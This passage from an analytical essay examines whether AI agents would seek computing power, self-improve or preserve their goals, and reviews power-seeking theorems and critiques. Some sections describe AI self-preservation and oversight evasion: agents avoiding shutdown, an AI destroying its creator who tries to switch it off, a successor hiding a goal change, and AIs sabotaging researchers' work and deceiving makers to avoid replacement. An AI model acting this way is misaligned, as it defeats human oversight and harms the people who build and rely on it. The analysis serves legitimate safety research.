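| 100 | 625 | 1,125 |
| 200 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 400 | 5,500 | 4,500 |

With 100 decisions left, buying the chip is better than doing nothing but worse than renting it. The agent should buy only if more than 200 decisions remain. Renting also limits the loss if the chip doesn't work, because the agent can stop paying.

Being able to rent hardware gives an agent less reason to own it but more reason to use more of it. The agent with 50 decisions left would have kept using its old processor if it could only buy. We should therefore expect different answers to whether agents will accumulate computers and whether they will use more computation.

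The expert advice that Bostrom mentions is a similar substitute, and an agent could also delegate a whole decision to a system that can already make it well. Both require trust, because an adviser may be wrong or have other interests, and checking the advice may take as much thought as making the decision. Renting a processor also requires trust, because its owner can raise the fee, inspect the work or refuse to renew. An agent that expected to be refused at a critical moment would have a reason to own its hardware even if renting were cheaper.

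### Whether costs fall as agents become more capable

A common reply is that these obstacles would hardly matter to a superintelligence. In Bostrom's example of self-copying probes, the agent needs only one successful launch for the whole expansion. Gallow reports hearing a more general version in conversation, that resources, technology and cognitive enhancement would be much easier for a superintelligence to obtain than for a person.

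He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want. Assuming that a superintelligence would face low costs therefore means assuming something about its desires, which is unjustified if almost any desires can go with almost any level of intelligence. One of Bostrom's historical examples supports him. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, which benefited mill owners, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them because the looms would make their skills obsolete.

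Gallow is right about losses of this kind. An agent that wants a forest left alone will mind felling it just as much after becoming cleverer. But much of what an agent gives up is progress towards its own goal, whatever that is. If it can design a processor in an hour instead of a year, it gives up less of that progress. Greater skill also makes failure less likely. Neither point assumes anything about what the agent wants, except that it has other uses for its time.

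Greater ability also makes an agent's time more valuable, which weakens the reply. Suppose an agent that achieves 10 points an hour needs 100 hours to build a computer, so it gives up 1,000 points. A more capable agent needs only 10 hours but achieves 100 points an hour, so it also gives up 1,000 points. Greater ability reduces this loss only if the agent's skill at acquiring things improves by a larger factor than its skill at everything else. The computer's benefit may also shrink, because an agent that already decides well has less to gain from deciding better.

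The probes avoid this problem because the agent doesn't have to build each one itself. The argument from falling costs is therefore good where one small effort brings continuing gains, and much weaker where each new processor takes a separate effort. Bostrom adds that even an unrivalled superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped if it foresaw no use for it, had a final goal that ruled it out, or had earlier bound itself not to develop it.

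### Regions and resources

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek resources or power. Their theorems are correct, but how far they apply to an agent deciding whether to get more computing capacity depends on how well their assumptions fit that agent.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in each one depend on the resources allocated there. Its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state.

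Their central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan that produces new resources in a region and, at every step, returns at least what it used. They illustrate it with solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. The formal definition is stricter than this example because it does not allow a step to use something that is only replaced later.

They prove three results about a region the agent could take resources from:

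- If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans for everywhere else, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
- If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, all its best plans do so.
- The same is true if it cares about the region a little. If the worst it could do there would lose it 10 points, and the resources would gain it 15 elsewhere, it won't leave the region alone.

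A toy model called the Bit Universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many as possible to be 1. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose it doesn't care about one region of ten bits, and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere. Under its best plans, it destroys all ten bits in that region, or all but one, because it has enough uses for the energy. If there were only three 0s elsewhere and all the other bits were already 1, it would need only three units of energy, so it could destroy three bits, change the three 0s to 1s and stop.

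Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to the Earth. They argue that anyone who claims a superintelligence indifferent to people would leave them alone must show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the planet's resources. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, enough to run a one-kilowatt heater for nearly three hours. Such an agent would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force. These figures show that the resources are valuable, but how much an agent would lose in a conflict depends on how powerful it already is, and the argument assumes that it is powerful enough to win.

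The model is also of little use for studying computing capacity, because its agent always finds the best plan, however hard that plan is to work out. A faster processor would not improve such an agent's decisions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise this and leave incentives to acquire computing power to future work on agents with limited abilities. They suggest a crude substitute, in which an agent can act only once every hundred turns until it obtains certain resources. In the model as it stands, the theorems support a reason to take energy and matter, but not a reason to get a better mind.

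### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* which actions would be best for most goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the policy that earns the most reward. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many shuffled versions favour each action, as Turner and Tadepalli later do in their Pac-Man example.

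In the theorems, the power of a state is roughly how well the agent could do from there, on average, across many goals. Suppose each state's reward is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in can expect 2/3, because it will pick the better one. With n states to choose from, it can expect n/(n + 1). More options are better on average in this example, but each adds less than the one before. Going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01, so an agent that had to give up 0.01 of reward for the tenth option should decline it.

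The most widely applicable theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. For most shuffled goals, these agents avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state they can never leave and they could end up in many others instead. From this, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

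If an agent maximises its average score over an endless future, the points it gives up to acquire a computer don't affect that average. Giving up 1,000 points lowers the average by 1 point over a thousand steps, by a thousandth of a point over a million, and by nothing over an endless run. Any lasting improvement is then worth any finite loss of points, as it was when Omohundro promised better performance forever.

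Turner and colleagues also have a result that holds whatever the agent's discount rate. It requires the larger set of possibilities to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. Buying a computer can easily violate it. Unless the agent could resell the computer for what it paid, the purchase would rule out everything else the money might have bought, and the possibilities with the computer might not contain a copy of the possibilities without it.

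Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and he makes three objections to this work. One is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs agents that try to gain control. This is fair, since Turner and colleagues only conjecture that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources. The objection matters less for the narrower claim that agents will want computing capacity, because an agent can rent a processor without disempowering anyone, but that claim still needs its own argument.

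For his second objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, in which an agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most shuffled goals favour going in. Either agents really would go in, and the danger is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, and the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

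The best reply is to accept the second alternative. An agent that wants paperclips gives every state in Dreamland the same low value, so it has no reason to add more of them, whereas ways of influencing a factory differ in respects it cares about. But this reply requires counting only the differences that matter to the agent's goal, and the theorems were supposed to work without our knowing the goal.

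Finally, Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the goal it has, and that shuffled versions of that goal needn't be goals it could easily have had. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but he didn't avoid becoming that person by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

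Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that some shuffles may be more likely than others. They also say that designers usually try to specify a good goal, although finding one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may be hard. So the disagreement is about how reliably training produces the intended goal, which counting can't settle. The count would be some guide to what to expect if training were very unreliable, but it matters less as training becomes more reliable.

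### Random desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what it would then do. His agent, Sia, assigns a value to every possible world. An observer who knows nothing about her desires expects each world to satisfy them equally well, thinks a world is as likely to exceed that expectation as to fall short of it, and learns nothing about how much she values one world from how much she values another.

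Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, such as buying a processor or not buying it, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more than two acts the odds can be uneven, but each act has some chance of being her favourite, at least 25 per cent if there are three acts and at least 12.5 per cent if there are four.

He finds three biases. First, if the values also follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Second, in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Third, she tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, can take only one, and must take the last if she has refused the rest. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best of all ten, so there is a 90 per cent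 chance that she waits.

Gallow finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. If anything, he thinks enhancement leaves more to chance, since Sia can't know what she will choose once enhanced. A bias towards having later choices also differs from a bias towards survival. If Sia could either play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ended the game, she might be more likely to play, because surviving each round would let her choose again.

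But a processor can give an agent more choice. Suppose a town will build either a bridge or a tunnel. Without a processor, Sia can't influence the decision, and the two are equally likely. With a free processor, she could make the option she prefers 90 per cent likely. If she cares only about what the town builds, any preference between the two gives her a reason to take the processor. If she has random, normally distributed desires about all four combinations (bridge or tunnel, with or without a processor), she takes it about 66 per cent of the time. Even a processor that made her preferred option certain would raise this to only about 70 per cent.

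The figure is so low because this Sia is as likely to care strongly about owning a processor as about the bridge. Gallow would say that nobody can rule this out, and that is reasonable as a model of complete ignorance, but it is a poor model of the agents in Bostrom's examples. An agent that wants only to count grains of sand cares about processors only as a means of counting, and the same would be true of most agents whose goals concern a few features of the world. Whether real AI systems will have goals like that is an empirical question.

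### Larger sets of possibilities

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of what Gallow rejects in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He considers an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent has more power in a position where it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

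He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. Beyond that, an observer knows almost nothing about its goal. Any utility function is possible, and swapping the values it assigns to two outcomes doesn't make it more or less likely.

Tarsney then compares positions in two main ways. One position is better than another by *inclusion* if it lets the agent bring about every lottery the other does, and some new ones. An agent with an unknown goal is more likely than not to choose the better position, since it loses nothing and may gain. A position is better by *interiority* if it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, so that whatever the agent could do in the other position, it can do slightly better in this one. Every agent that cares about the outcome at all will then choose it.

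Suppose an agent can aim for any of three prizes, A, B and C. With its present computer, it gets the prize it aims for half the time and otherwise gets one of the other two with equal probability. With a better computer, it gets the prize it aims for 60 per cent of the time. The better computer is superior by interiority, and every agent with a preference among the prizes wants it. If the better computer helped only with getting A, it would be superior by inclusion, and an agent that cared only about B would gain nothing from it.

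Tarsney fits several of Bostrom's instrumental goals into this scheme. Free information can't reduce what an agent can do, since the agent can ignore it. He counts cognitive enhancement that extracts more from existing evidence as a way of getting information, so it can only expand what the agent can do. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might expand it in every direction, though he admits that this claim about resources involves "quite a bit of idealization". A faster processor doesn't help an agent that has already found the best action.

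Gallow had warned that results like these are too easy to prove. If power means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect those. Tarsney replies that the results also bear on what an agent would sacrifice, because an agent will accept some small sacrifice or risk to get an improvement that makes it strictly better off.

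In the prize example, suppose a failed attempt to get the better computer leaves the agent with its least favourite prize. An agent that wants only A has an expected utility of 0.5 without the computer and 0.6 with it, so it accepts a risk of failure of up to one in six. An agent that is equally happy with A or B would go from 0.75 to 0.8, so it accepts a risk of up to one in sixteen. Every other possible goal gives a limit between these two. All agents with a preference therefore try to get the computer if the risk is below one in sixteen, and none do if it is above one in six.

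No agent in this example can score more than 1. Because Tarsney allows only a finite number of outcomes, utility in his model is always bounded. An agent therefore doesn't need unbounded utility to accept some risk for more computing capacity.

Interiority also avoids Thorstad's complaint about shuffled goals, since it covers every goal except complete indifference, including the agent's actual goal. Dreamland isn't a problem for it either, because an agent can't make paperclips there, no matter how many ways it can count sheep, so going in doesn't widen its range.

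### Why most options stay unranked

Real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority. An agent that spends its money on a computer can't spend it on anything else, so it gains some lotteries and loses others. Tarsney grants that most choices, perhaps all, involve such a trade-off. He compares his results to the theorem that free information is never harmful, which is worth knowing even though information is rarely free.

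He therefore tries looser comparisons, in which one position counts as more powerful than another if its range includes the other's after the outcomes are relabelled. If the relabelled range lies in the interior of the larger one, an agent with an unknown goal is still more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But he proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two an agent with an unknown goal will favour.

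The proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose an agent will get one of ten prizes. In the first position, it can rule out any one prize, and then gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one prize to 25 per cent, with the other nine equally likely. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two agents.

| Agent | Can rule out one prize | Can favour one prize |
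|---|---|---|
| Values nine prizes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Values one prize at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent is satisfied with every outcome but one and wants to prevent that one, while the second is satisfied with only one outcome and wants a better chance of it. Which position is more powerful depends on the agent's goal. The same may be true of what an agent buys. An agent that wants to avoid one disaster may prefer a backup generator to a faster processor, while an agent that hopes for one breakthrough may prefer the processor.

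Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can do anything it could do from any other position, so no position is better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about changes its expected utility only slightly.

An agent might also risk much more for absolute power, which in the example with three prizes would give it its favourite for certain. The agent that wants only A would accept up to an even chance of getting its least favourite prize, compared with one in six for the better computer. The agent that is happy with A or B would accept up to one chance in four. But an agent that could already expect a value of 0.99 would accept only one in a hundred, so Tarsney excludes agents whose prospects are already very good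 or who would have to give up a great deal.

He thinks instrumental convergence may reveal little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power often means giving up a quiet life. He also leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have serious consequences. That calculation would be the most useful one for predicting acquisition, but it would require a well-supported estimate of which goals AI agents are likely to have and of what they would risk by acting on them.

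## Whether a self-improving agent keeps its goal and can foresee the gain

An agent may lose its goal while improving its own mind. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to deliberate carefully before they modify themselves. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, makes it want to burn them.

The running example shows how much risk is worth taking. The agent nets 57.5 points per decision and would net 73.75 with an improvement that halved its loss from each block of thought. Suppose the improvement is free, but has a probability q of giving the agent a new goal that is worthless by its present standards. The agent gains on average if

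(1 − q) × 73.75 > 57.5

so it should accept a risk of up to 22 per cent. If the new goal would lose 57.5 points per decision by the agent's present standards, as burning books might, the limit falls to about 12 per cent.

The number of decisions left doesn't appear in this calculation, because a corrupted goal spoils every later decision, so the expected loss grows with that number as fast as the expected gain. A long horizon does help an agent meet the acquisition condition when the price is fixed. But if the improvement is free, an agent with a million decisions ahead should be no more willing to risk corrupting its goal than one with a hundred.

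### Four kinds of change

Some improvements put the goal at much greater risk than others. The table runs from the safest to the most dangerous.

| Change | What carries over | How the agent could lose its goal |
|---|---|---|
| The same program on faster or more processors | The whole program, including the goal | Copies compete with each other, or great speed changes the agent's priorities |
| A faster subroutine, with a proof that it gives the same answers | Everything except the time taken | The proof, or the statement of what the subroutine should do, contains a mistake |
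| Retraining | The basic design, but not everything learned | Training instils new goals along with new skills |
| A newly designed successor | Only what the agent manages to build in | The agent fails to state, instil or check the goal |

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement, but thinks even this could create new priorities. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would find the physical world extremely slow, and would probably behave very differently from the person it was copied from. This is a good reason to expect new instrumental goals but a weaker reason to expect new final goals, since an AI that wants only to make paperclips could keep that goal while thinking a thousand times faster.

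Extra processors bring another danger if the agent uses them to run copies of itself. If its goal is to maximise the metal that it personally bends, each copy will want to bend the metal in the original's place. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. The problem doesn't arise if the agent wants metal bent no matter who bends it, and an agent might also avoid it by deleting each copy after a single task.

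A verified subroutine is safe because it gives the rest of the program the same answers as before, but faster. The method works for tasks with an exact specification, such as sorting a list, but nobody can write an exact specification for noticing what matters in a photograph.

An agent may have reason to make one of these changes but not another. Suppose a faster processor and a new successor would each raise the agent's net total to 73.75 points per decision, but the processor has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the goal and the successor a 30 per cent chance. After allowing for the risk, the processor is worth about 73.7 points per decision and the successor 51.6, which is less than the agent already gets. At that risk, the successor would have to net more than 82 points per decision to be worth building. Even a perfect reasoner could get no more than 100 points per decision, so the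 agent should refuse any successor with more than a 42.5 per cent chance of having a worthless goal.

### Salib's case against self-improvement

Salib, a law professor, argues that if the usual argument about AI risk gives people a reason to fear a more capable AI, it gives the same reason to a less capable AI considering whether to improve itself. That argument combines Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the premise that aligning a highly capable system (making it share its creator's goals) is hard.

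He imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. When the creator tries to switch it off, the new system destroys the creator, because it can't collect steel if it is off.

The paperclip-making AI might try to avoid this by giving the new system the same objective function it has, the formula that scores a system during training. If the formula gives each system credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the AI has created a stronger competitor. If both systems share a single score, they no longer compete, but Salib sees a deeper problem, which is that a trained system may not have the goal its objective function rewards.

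He describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests. Each chest needed a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys at least as much as chests. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means learning a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

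Suppose the paperclip-making AI learned in the same way to value bending metal. It retrains itself on its original objective function, and the new version discovers that casting paperclips is quicker than bending them. The new version does better on the objective function, but it no longer bends metal, which is what the original AI valued. To prevent this, the original AI would have to find its real goal among billions of learned numbers and transfer it to the new version. People can't yet do this reliably for the systems they build, and Salib expects the AI to find it about as hard.

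Salib mentions one earlier academic paper that formally examines whether an AI would have reason to improve itself. Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* uses economic models to argue that an AI might choose not to improve itself. By Salib's account, the models assume that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it can't solve the alignment problem. Salib considers both assumptions contestable and doesn't rely on them. He allows that an AI might learn to align its successors, so the timing of that discovery matters.

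### Which improvements the case leaves standing

An obvious reply to Salib is that an agent can improve a great deal without changing its goal. It could get faster processors, attach a search engine, gather better data about the world, or train narrow programs to use as tools. Salib answers that building better hardware might take something as conspicuous as a semiconductor factory, so people would have a better chance of noticing and stopping it. But an agent that can rent processors doesn't need a factory. His argument therefore gives an agent much more reason to avoid retraining itself or creating successors than to avoid acquiring computing capacity. It might even give the agent more reason to acquire hardware, since an agent that dares not redesign its mind has fewer other ways to improve its decisions.

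Another reply is that simple goals are easier to pass on. An AI that wants only paperclips might be able to check that its successor wants them too, while an AI with something like human values would have far more to check. If so, caution would restrain the AIs that people have least reason to fear. The reply works for Omohundro's chess robot, which can copy its utility function because it is a short formula. It works less well for a trained system, where any particular goal is hard to find and instill, even one that takes only a few words to state. Salib also doubts that learned goals would look as coherent as the one in his example, bending metal.

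An agent might instead change itself in small steps, test each new version and keep a backup. But a version with a new goal would have no reason to restore the old goal, and might hide the change. The original version would have to stay in control during the tests, which becomes harder as the new version becomes more capable.

The risk an agent will accept also depends on how much it stands to lose. In the example, the agent refuses a 30 per cent risk because it already does well. If it expected people to replace it soon, and this halved its present prospects from an average of 57.5 points per decision to 28.75, it would accept a risk of up to 61 per cent for an improvement that kept it running and netted 73.75.

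### The order in which abilities arrive

Salib thinks an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its present goals.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align the result |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause |
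| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

He considers the third row the most likely because he expects AI to gain the easier abilities first. To see the risk, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires both this understanding and expertise in machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that also has the right goal. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, a few can improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

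Salib also argues that some of the alarming orders would be good news if they were likely. People can already improve AI, so if aligning it were easier than improving it, they should be able to solve alignment soon.

Salib's ranking is plausible for an AI that improves itself through deliberate research, but an AI might also improve by trying many changes and keeping whatever worked, without much understanding of its own goals. Salib replies that such an AI would see the danger and stop when it reached roughly human ability, since nearly all people can see it. This assumes that the AI's skills develop together, but it could become far better than people at engineering while remaining poor at thinking about its own future goals.

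The table also assumes that an AI will wait if it sees a risk, but whether it should depends on the size of the risk and the benefit of the improvement. An AI that learns to align its successors with itself may still have goals that are bad for people, so it could endanger them once it stops waiting.

Salib predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". When he wrote, GPT-4 did not seem very good at machine-learning research. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, and models have kept improving. But people still decide which models to build, so the continued improvement is only a weak test of his prediction.

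### Agreeing not to improve

Even if every AI preferred not to improve itself, each might do so in case the others did. Salib doubts that people can escape this kind of race but thinks AIs might. They could prove their intentions by showing each other their code, if the others could understand it. An AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could infer the copy's plans from its own. Also, only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves, and the first would have no other AI to coordinate with.

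The kind of race determines what it takes for the sides to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the others do, so an agreement needs enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back as long as everyone else does, so it only needs to be confident that they will. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, because a dangerous successor could destroy its maker along with everyone else.

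This is less likely for hardware, which an AI can add with little risk to its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes experiments in which two programs repeatedly play matching pennies. Each places a coin heads up or tails up, and one program wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Each program uses a lookup table to learn its opponent's habits, and the table's length represents the program's computing resources. The table grows when the program wins and shrinks when it loses. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually got all the resources and the other could never recover. More frequent random choices made the contest stable because they gave the opponent less of a pattern to exploit. AIs in a contest like this would find it much harder to agree to stop buying processors than not to redesign their minds.

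People would also have to stop making better AIs, and Salib suggests that the AIs might try to make them stop. The AIs could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware. Like people, they would have reason to fear a more powerful system, but they would also have a motive of their own, because their owners would probably stop running them once something better was available. Such sabotage might protect people from superintelligence, but the AIs would have to deceive their makers and attack their makers' work.

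### Whether reason requires an agent to keep its goal

So far the argument has assumed that an agent wants its future self to have the same goal. In the standard example, from *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a paperclip maximiser considers whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. It keeps its present goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the conditions more exactly. The agent must care only about maximising its utility function and be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function, in which case it would never choose the action.

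Sometimes, however, an agent's present goal gives it reason to change that goal. If a more powerful AI captured the paperclip maximiser and ordered it to care about ecosystems, obeying might lead to more paperclips than refusing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. Omohundro mentions an agent that comes to value retaliation in itself, even when retaliating harms the agent, and lets others see the change so that they will leave it alone. He also allows that an agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.

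Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, make a more basic objection. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, because an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. It hasn't yet failed when it drops the goal, and it no longer has that goal afterwards.

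Critics tested the timing argument with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and does nothing on the second. The timing argument implies that she is never irrational. One critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall painted and is turning down a necessary means to it. Southan and his co-authors hold that this isn't a failure of means-rationality when what she gives up is the goal itself, since she can fail to achieve the goal only after she no longer has it. The critic answered that neglecting a necessary means is irrational whether or not the person still has the goal when the failure comes.

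Much of the dispute depends on how an agent scores the future. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips on Monday. It can then keep its goal or switch to wanting cakes, in which case it would make ten cakes on Tuesday.

| | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips |
| Tuesday | 10 paperclips | 10 cakes |
| Score by Monday's goal | 20 | 10 |
| Score by each day's own goal | 20 | 20 |

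An agent keeps Monday's goal if it scores both days by that goal. If it instead scores each day by that day's goal, it doesn't mind switching to cakes, but it would switch at once to a goal so easy that Tuesday scored a thousand. In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, critics argued that the paper's conclusion requires an agent that either ignores the future or scores each day by that day's goal. Southan denied assuming either. He granted that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and claimed only that dropping the goal isn't instrumentally irrational.

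The critics are right about the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom usually describe. A paperclip maximiser wants there to be more paperclips, including tomorrow's, and it counts tomorrow's paperclips now even though it might not care about them then. But the timing problem shows that the usual argument needs an unstated premise, that the agent cares about what happens after its goal has changed. Having a goal may not guarantee this. Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires is biased towards keeping them is consistent with this, because a bias doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep them.

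The timing problem weakens part of Salib's case. He says that an AI shouldn't turn itself into a system with a different goal, because the result would be abhorrent to it "at the moment of decision". If Southan and his co-authors are right, instrumental reason alone doesn't rule out that change. An AI that wants to bend metal could retrain itself to prefer casting without ever failing at a goal it had at the time.

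The timing problem doesn't remove an AI's reason for caution if the AI builds a separate successor and continues to exist. If the successor takes the metal for casting while the original AI still wants it bent, the original fails at a goal it still has. Salib's argument is therefore strongest where an AI would have to exist alongside what it builds.

None of this gives an AI a reason to improve itself. An agent that can drop its goal might choose one it can achieve without a better mind. But a faster processor could help with many of the goals it might adopt later, so uncertainty about those goals doesn't by itself make the processor worthless.

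### Foreseeing what a better reasoner would find

Even an agent that is sure it will keep its goal has to judge a better mind using its current one. It can't work out exactly what the better mind would conclude, because if it could, it wouldn't need the better mind. To value a single computation, though, an agent needs only the probabilities of the possible results. It may be able to estimate these well for a familiar program on a faster machine, but not for a way of reasoning that nobody has tried.

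In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a solution called the *Gödel machine*, which runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs about itself. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, software and utility function, and the available information about its environment. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The comparison includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the machine passes up a small improvement if waiting has higher expected utility. The new code can replace any part of the machine, including the proof search.

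This both protects the goal and establishes the value of the rewrite, because the machine's proof must refer to its present utility function. But the machine must pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named it, showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable and can't prove its own consistency. The machine therefore can't prove that a successor using the same axioms will never prove something false. In practice, the larger obstacle is proving claims about the outside world. The machine may be able to prove that a new subroutine sorts a list in fewer steps, but how many more games a faster processor would win depends on opponents that the axioms may describe badly.

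Hibbard has the agent estimate the gain instead. He points out that an agent can't use limited resources to simulate what it would compute with greater ones, and that the environment doesn't pause while it tries. His *self-modelling agent* calculates from its history how much value followed each past action. It learns a model that predicts this value and uses it to score the actions now available, including ones that would increase its computing resources. It then takes the action with the highest score. The agent can estimate the gain from how well agents like itself have done with more resources, without working out how the better mind would reason.

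Hibbard cites a 2013 study in which Ferreira found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. An agent can use such a relationship to predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

Estimates can also mislead. Suppose the agent in the running example has used machines with room for zero, one and two blocks, and has seen gains of 40 points from the first block and 15 from the second. If it assumes that each gain will be the same fraction of the one before, it will expect room for a third block to add 5.6 points and room for a fourth to add 2.1. The true figures are 2.5 and zero. At a price of 4 points, the agent would buy room for the third block and lose 1.5 points overall. Where gains come only beyond a threshold, the same method would make the agent give up too early.

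Hibbard proposes to give the agent experience before it is free to act. At first it only observes. Its designers then force various improvements on it, and even some damage, so that it learns how each affects its results. It chooses for itself only after that. This training is most useful for changes similar to those the agent has tried, such as another increase in memory or speed. Schmidhuber's method suits a subroutine with an exact specification. Neither method helps an agent much in judging a successor that reasons in an entirely new way.

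Hibbard also proves that a certain kind of agent will never choose to change its utility function. Another policy could have higher expected utility only if it did better in some situation, but the agent already picks the best action and policy in every situation. The proof assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function, which is the point at issue in the timing problem. It also assumes that the agent has enough computing power to do all the calculations exactly, so it doesn't cover an agent that could use another processor.

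Hibbard accepts that he has no such proof for self-modelling agents. He recommends estimating and minimizing the chance that an agent departs from its design. One of his precautions is to give the agent no action that explicitly rewrites its own program, while still letting the program use more resources. Omohundro would expect a capable agent to look for a way around that restriction. But with no past rewrites to learn from, a self-modelling agent would have little basis for predicting that a rewrite would help.

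## What present AI systems do with computing resources

The last of the seven premises is that an agent will notice when a better computer would help it and then try to get one. Researchers can test this premise on existing AI systems, but the results are easy to misread because a system may use more computing power for reasons unrelated to its goals.

If a language model uses twice as many processors this month as last month because its developer moved it to a bigger machine, the change shows only what the developer wanted. If the developer told the model to rent more processors and it did, the model has shown an ability, but it was following an instruction. The premise requires a model that is given a final goal, such as winning chess games, infers that more processors would help, and pursues them as an instrumental goal. A test of this has to rule out that anyone told the model to get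 the processors. It should also show that the model stops trying to get them when they wouldn't help.

### Sharing a budget between questions

An agent that values computing power for what it can do should use the power it has where it achieves the most. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* by giving exams to seven reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each with a stated point value. Each model had one token budget for the whole exam and was told to get the highest total score. It could take the questions in any order, skip some, or return to them later.

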